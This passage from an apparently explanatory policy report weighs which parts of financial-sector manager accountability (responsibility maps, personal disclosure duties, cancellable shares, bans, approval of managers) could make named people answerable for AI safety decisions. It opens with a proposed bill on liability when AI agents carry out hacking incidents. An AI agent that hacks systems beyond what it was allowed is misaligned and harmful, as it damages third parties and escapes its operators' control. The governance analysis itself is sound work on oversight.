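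A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). This would give companies a stronger reason to control their agents, but someone would still have to establish which manager had failed to do so.

### What could be copied without a licensing system

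Lawmakers could adopt some parts of the financial regime without creating a full regulator:

| Part | Does it need a licensing system? | Evidence from finance | Inference about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibilities map | No | Managers report clearer duties, but no study shows fewer failures | Investigators would know whom to question first |
| Duty to disclose | No | UK regulators have punished dishonest managers more often than careless ones | Probably the easiest duty to enforce |
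| Cancellable shares | No | Boards often need outside pressure to use them | Could influence employees, but hardly affect founders |
| Reasonable-steps test | Not formally | Successful cases are rare, even with supervisors | Courts could handle clear cases, but would struggle with technical disputes |
| Bans | Not always | APRA's register lists no new bans for years after courts took over the decision | Could deter founders, if a regulator or court used them |
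| Approval of managers | Yes | Regulators can reject weak candidates, but nobody knows how many bad managers this keeps out | Could stop a company from appointing an unqualified safety head |
| Supervisors with power to act | Yes | They can intervene before a failure, but sometimes act too late | Could stop a release while tests were still missing |

The responsibilities map would be the simplest to introduce. California already requires large developers to publish how they govern safety, so it could also require them to name the person responsible for each decision. A company could publish a map without waiting for a law.

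A personal duty to disclose does not need a licensing system either. The UK's Online Safety Act can make a named manager answerable for the information a company gives Ofcom, although the company needs no licence to operate. An AI law could do the same for information about test results and incidents. In September 2026, US senators were discussing whether to let the commerce secretary demand proof that AI developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). If such a law also required a named manager to vouch for that proof, officials could hold the manager responsible for false or missing information.

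The reasonable-steps test could exist without licences, but it would work much better with them. After the hospital attack, a court could judge Nadia's decision using her emails and the tester's report. On 28 May, a supervisor working inside the company could have asked about the nine tests and, with the right powers, stopped the release until they were finished.
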